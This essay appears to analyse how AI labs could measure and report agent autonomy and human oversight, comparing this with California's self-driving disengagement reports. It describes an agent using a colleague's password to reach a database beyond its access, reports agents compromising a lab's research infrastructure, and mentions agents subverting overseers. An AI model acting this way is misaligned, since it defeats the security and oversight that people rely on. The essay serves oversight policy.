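An agent can finish its task by unsafe means. Suppose the invoice agent lacks access to the payments database, finds a colleague's password in an old script and uses it to check the refunds. It fixes the bug, passes every test and needs no help, so it counts as an unassisted success. A security team would prefer an agent that stopped and asked for access, but that agent would not count as an unassisted success.

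Success rates for OpenAI's research tasks generally rose in the months before the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. These rates measure only whether an agent did what a researcher asked, and an agent can do that while also doing something nobody would have allowed. Safety teams need a separate record of such violations.

Interventions can also fall because people have stopped checking the agents' work. Chan and colleagues distinguish a company's capacity for oversight from the oversight it actually performs, because a lab may have skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools and still decide that using them costs too much. To tell whether fewer interventions reflect better agents or weaker review, a lab could plant known faults in some of its agents' work and count how many the reviewers catch. If interventions halve while reviewers still catch nine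 out of ten planted faults, the agents have probably improved, but if reviewers now catch only three, the higher autonomy rate is a warning that review has weakened.

For this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend reading several measures together. They give the example of a lab where AI makes more of the high-stakes decisions while people also find more defects in the AI's work, either of which might be harmless alone.

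### The case for compulsory reporting

OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, because people can't have an informed debate about something they can't see. Anthropic's August report, published under a voluntary system, supports this argument. The public read that the speed-up was below two, while METR read that it might already be above two. Outsiders learned of the difference only because Anthropic had given METR access.

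Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators, who could then check such figures. Chan and Huamani report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also supports giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. But METR did its assessment at Anthropic's invitation, and a company with something to hide could choose not to invite anyone. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full findings, an idea from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

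What should companies report? Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, and an agent's ability to do AI research is only one of them. They recommend that companies start with those that are fairly easy to collect:

- test results and staff surveys, kept separately for safety research and capabilities research
- which high-stakes decisions AI makes or influences
- how researchers divide their time
- what agents have permission to do
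- the number of researchers, the use of computing power, and how much research spending goes on capital such as computers instead of people

Figures on a lab's output, research staff and computer spending would be harder to misreport than a success rate, because payrolls and invoices already record much of this information. If a lab's output grew while its research staff shrank and its spending on computers rose, outsiders could infer that machines were doing more of the work without relying on anyone's definition of an intervention. But the inference would be uncertain, because a lab might also spend more on computers when chips become more expensive.

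Other measures need more effort. To find out how well oversight works, a company would have to recheck past work and count the errors reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues also want records of subversion incidents, in which an AI system works against the people overseeing it.

### Gaming, secrecy and self-assessment

A company that sells coding agents wants its autonomy rate to look high. If a law imposed burdens above a certain rate, the same company would want it to look low and could easily arrange that. It could require an engineer to click "approve" before an agent's work counts as finished, so that no task would count as fully autonomous. It could also give agents harder tasks or count more human actions as interventions. A regulator can make this harder by asking for several measures that gaming would move in different directions. For example, a meaningless approval step would lower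 the autonomy rate, but time records would show that engineers spent only seconds on each approval.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Details of how agents speed up training may help competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Publishing these details could therefore speed up the whole industry, which safety rules are supposed to prevent. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect sensitive measures in confidence and publish only industry totals.

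Industry averages would protect companies' secrets but could hide the largest speed-up, which matters most. If four labs have speed-ups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.5, the average is 1.5, and readers couldn't tell that one lab had more than doubled its pace. Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would be more useful, although competitors might guess whose it was.

Companies also evaluate their own models. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none assessed whether it had reached OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses such a threshold, because the company has a commercial interest in continuing development. But outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too, since they depend on the company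 for access and may hesitate to publish a conclusion that would end that access.

Methods also change quickly, often for good reasons. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and was using version 3.4 by July. In April, it reworded its threshold for AI research after readers found the language unclear, and said the change did not significantly alter the substance. Better definitions are welcome, but they make it harder for a regulator to compare figures over time. Companies could calculate the figure both ways for at least one period, as statistical agencies often do when they revise an index.

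### California's disengagement reports

California has required companies to report a similar measure for self-driving cars. From the mid-2010s, its Department of Motor Vehicles made companies with testing permits report each year how many miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode. They also had to list every disengagement, meaning each time the self-driving system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. For each one, they gave the date, the type of road, the cause, and who or what had ended the autonomous driving.

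Journalists soon used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, which is close to an autonomy rate for driving. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Baidu ranked higher, but with only six disengagements, the 95% confidence interval for its figure runs from roughly 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so the data couldn't show which company's cars needed less help.

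The companies also drove in different places. A car driving around a quiet suburb will have fewer disengagements than one driving through central San Francisco, just as an agent given easy tasks will need fewer corrections. A company could improve its figure by avoiding difficult streets, although a developer who wants to find faults should test on those streets.

The definition also left room for judgement. A careful test driver takes over before anyone can know whether the car would have coped. Google replayed such moments in a simulator to see what the car would have done without the driver, much as a tester could replay a coding session without the developer's correction. Companies also differed in which disengagements they counted. Apple reported about one per mile for 2018, but during that year it began to count only "important" ones, which occurred about once every 2,000 miles.

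Waymo and other companies came to argue that the disengagement rate was a poor guide to safety. It could also discourage test drivers from taking over when they should. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars that carried customers under a deployment permit, so the figures left out the vehicles that most affected the public.

In April 2025, the DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement reports with reports of specific events, including system failures that affect driving, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck in the road. The closest equivalent for AI research would be to report each time an agent gets round its restrictions, along with how many agent actions the company monitored. Without that number, a company that stopped monitoring its agents could truthfully report that it found no incidents.
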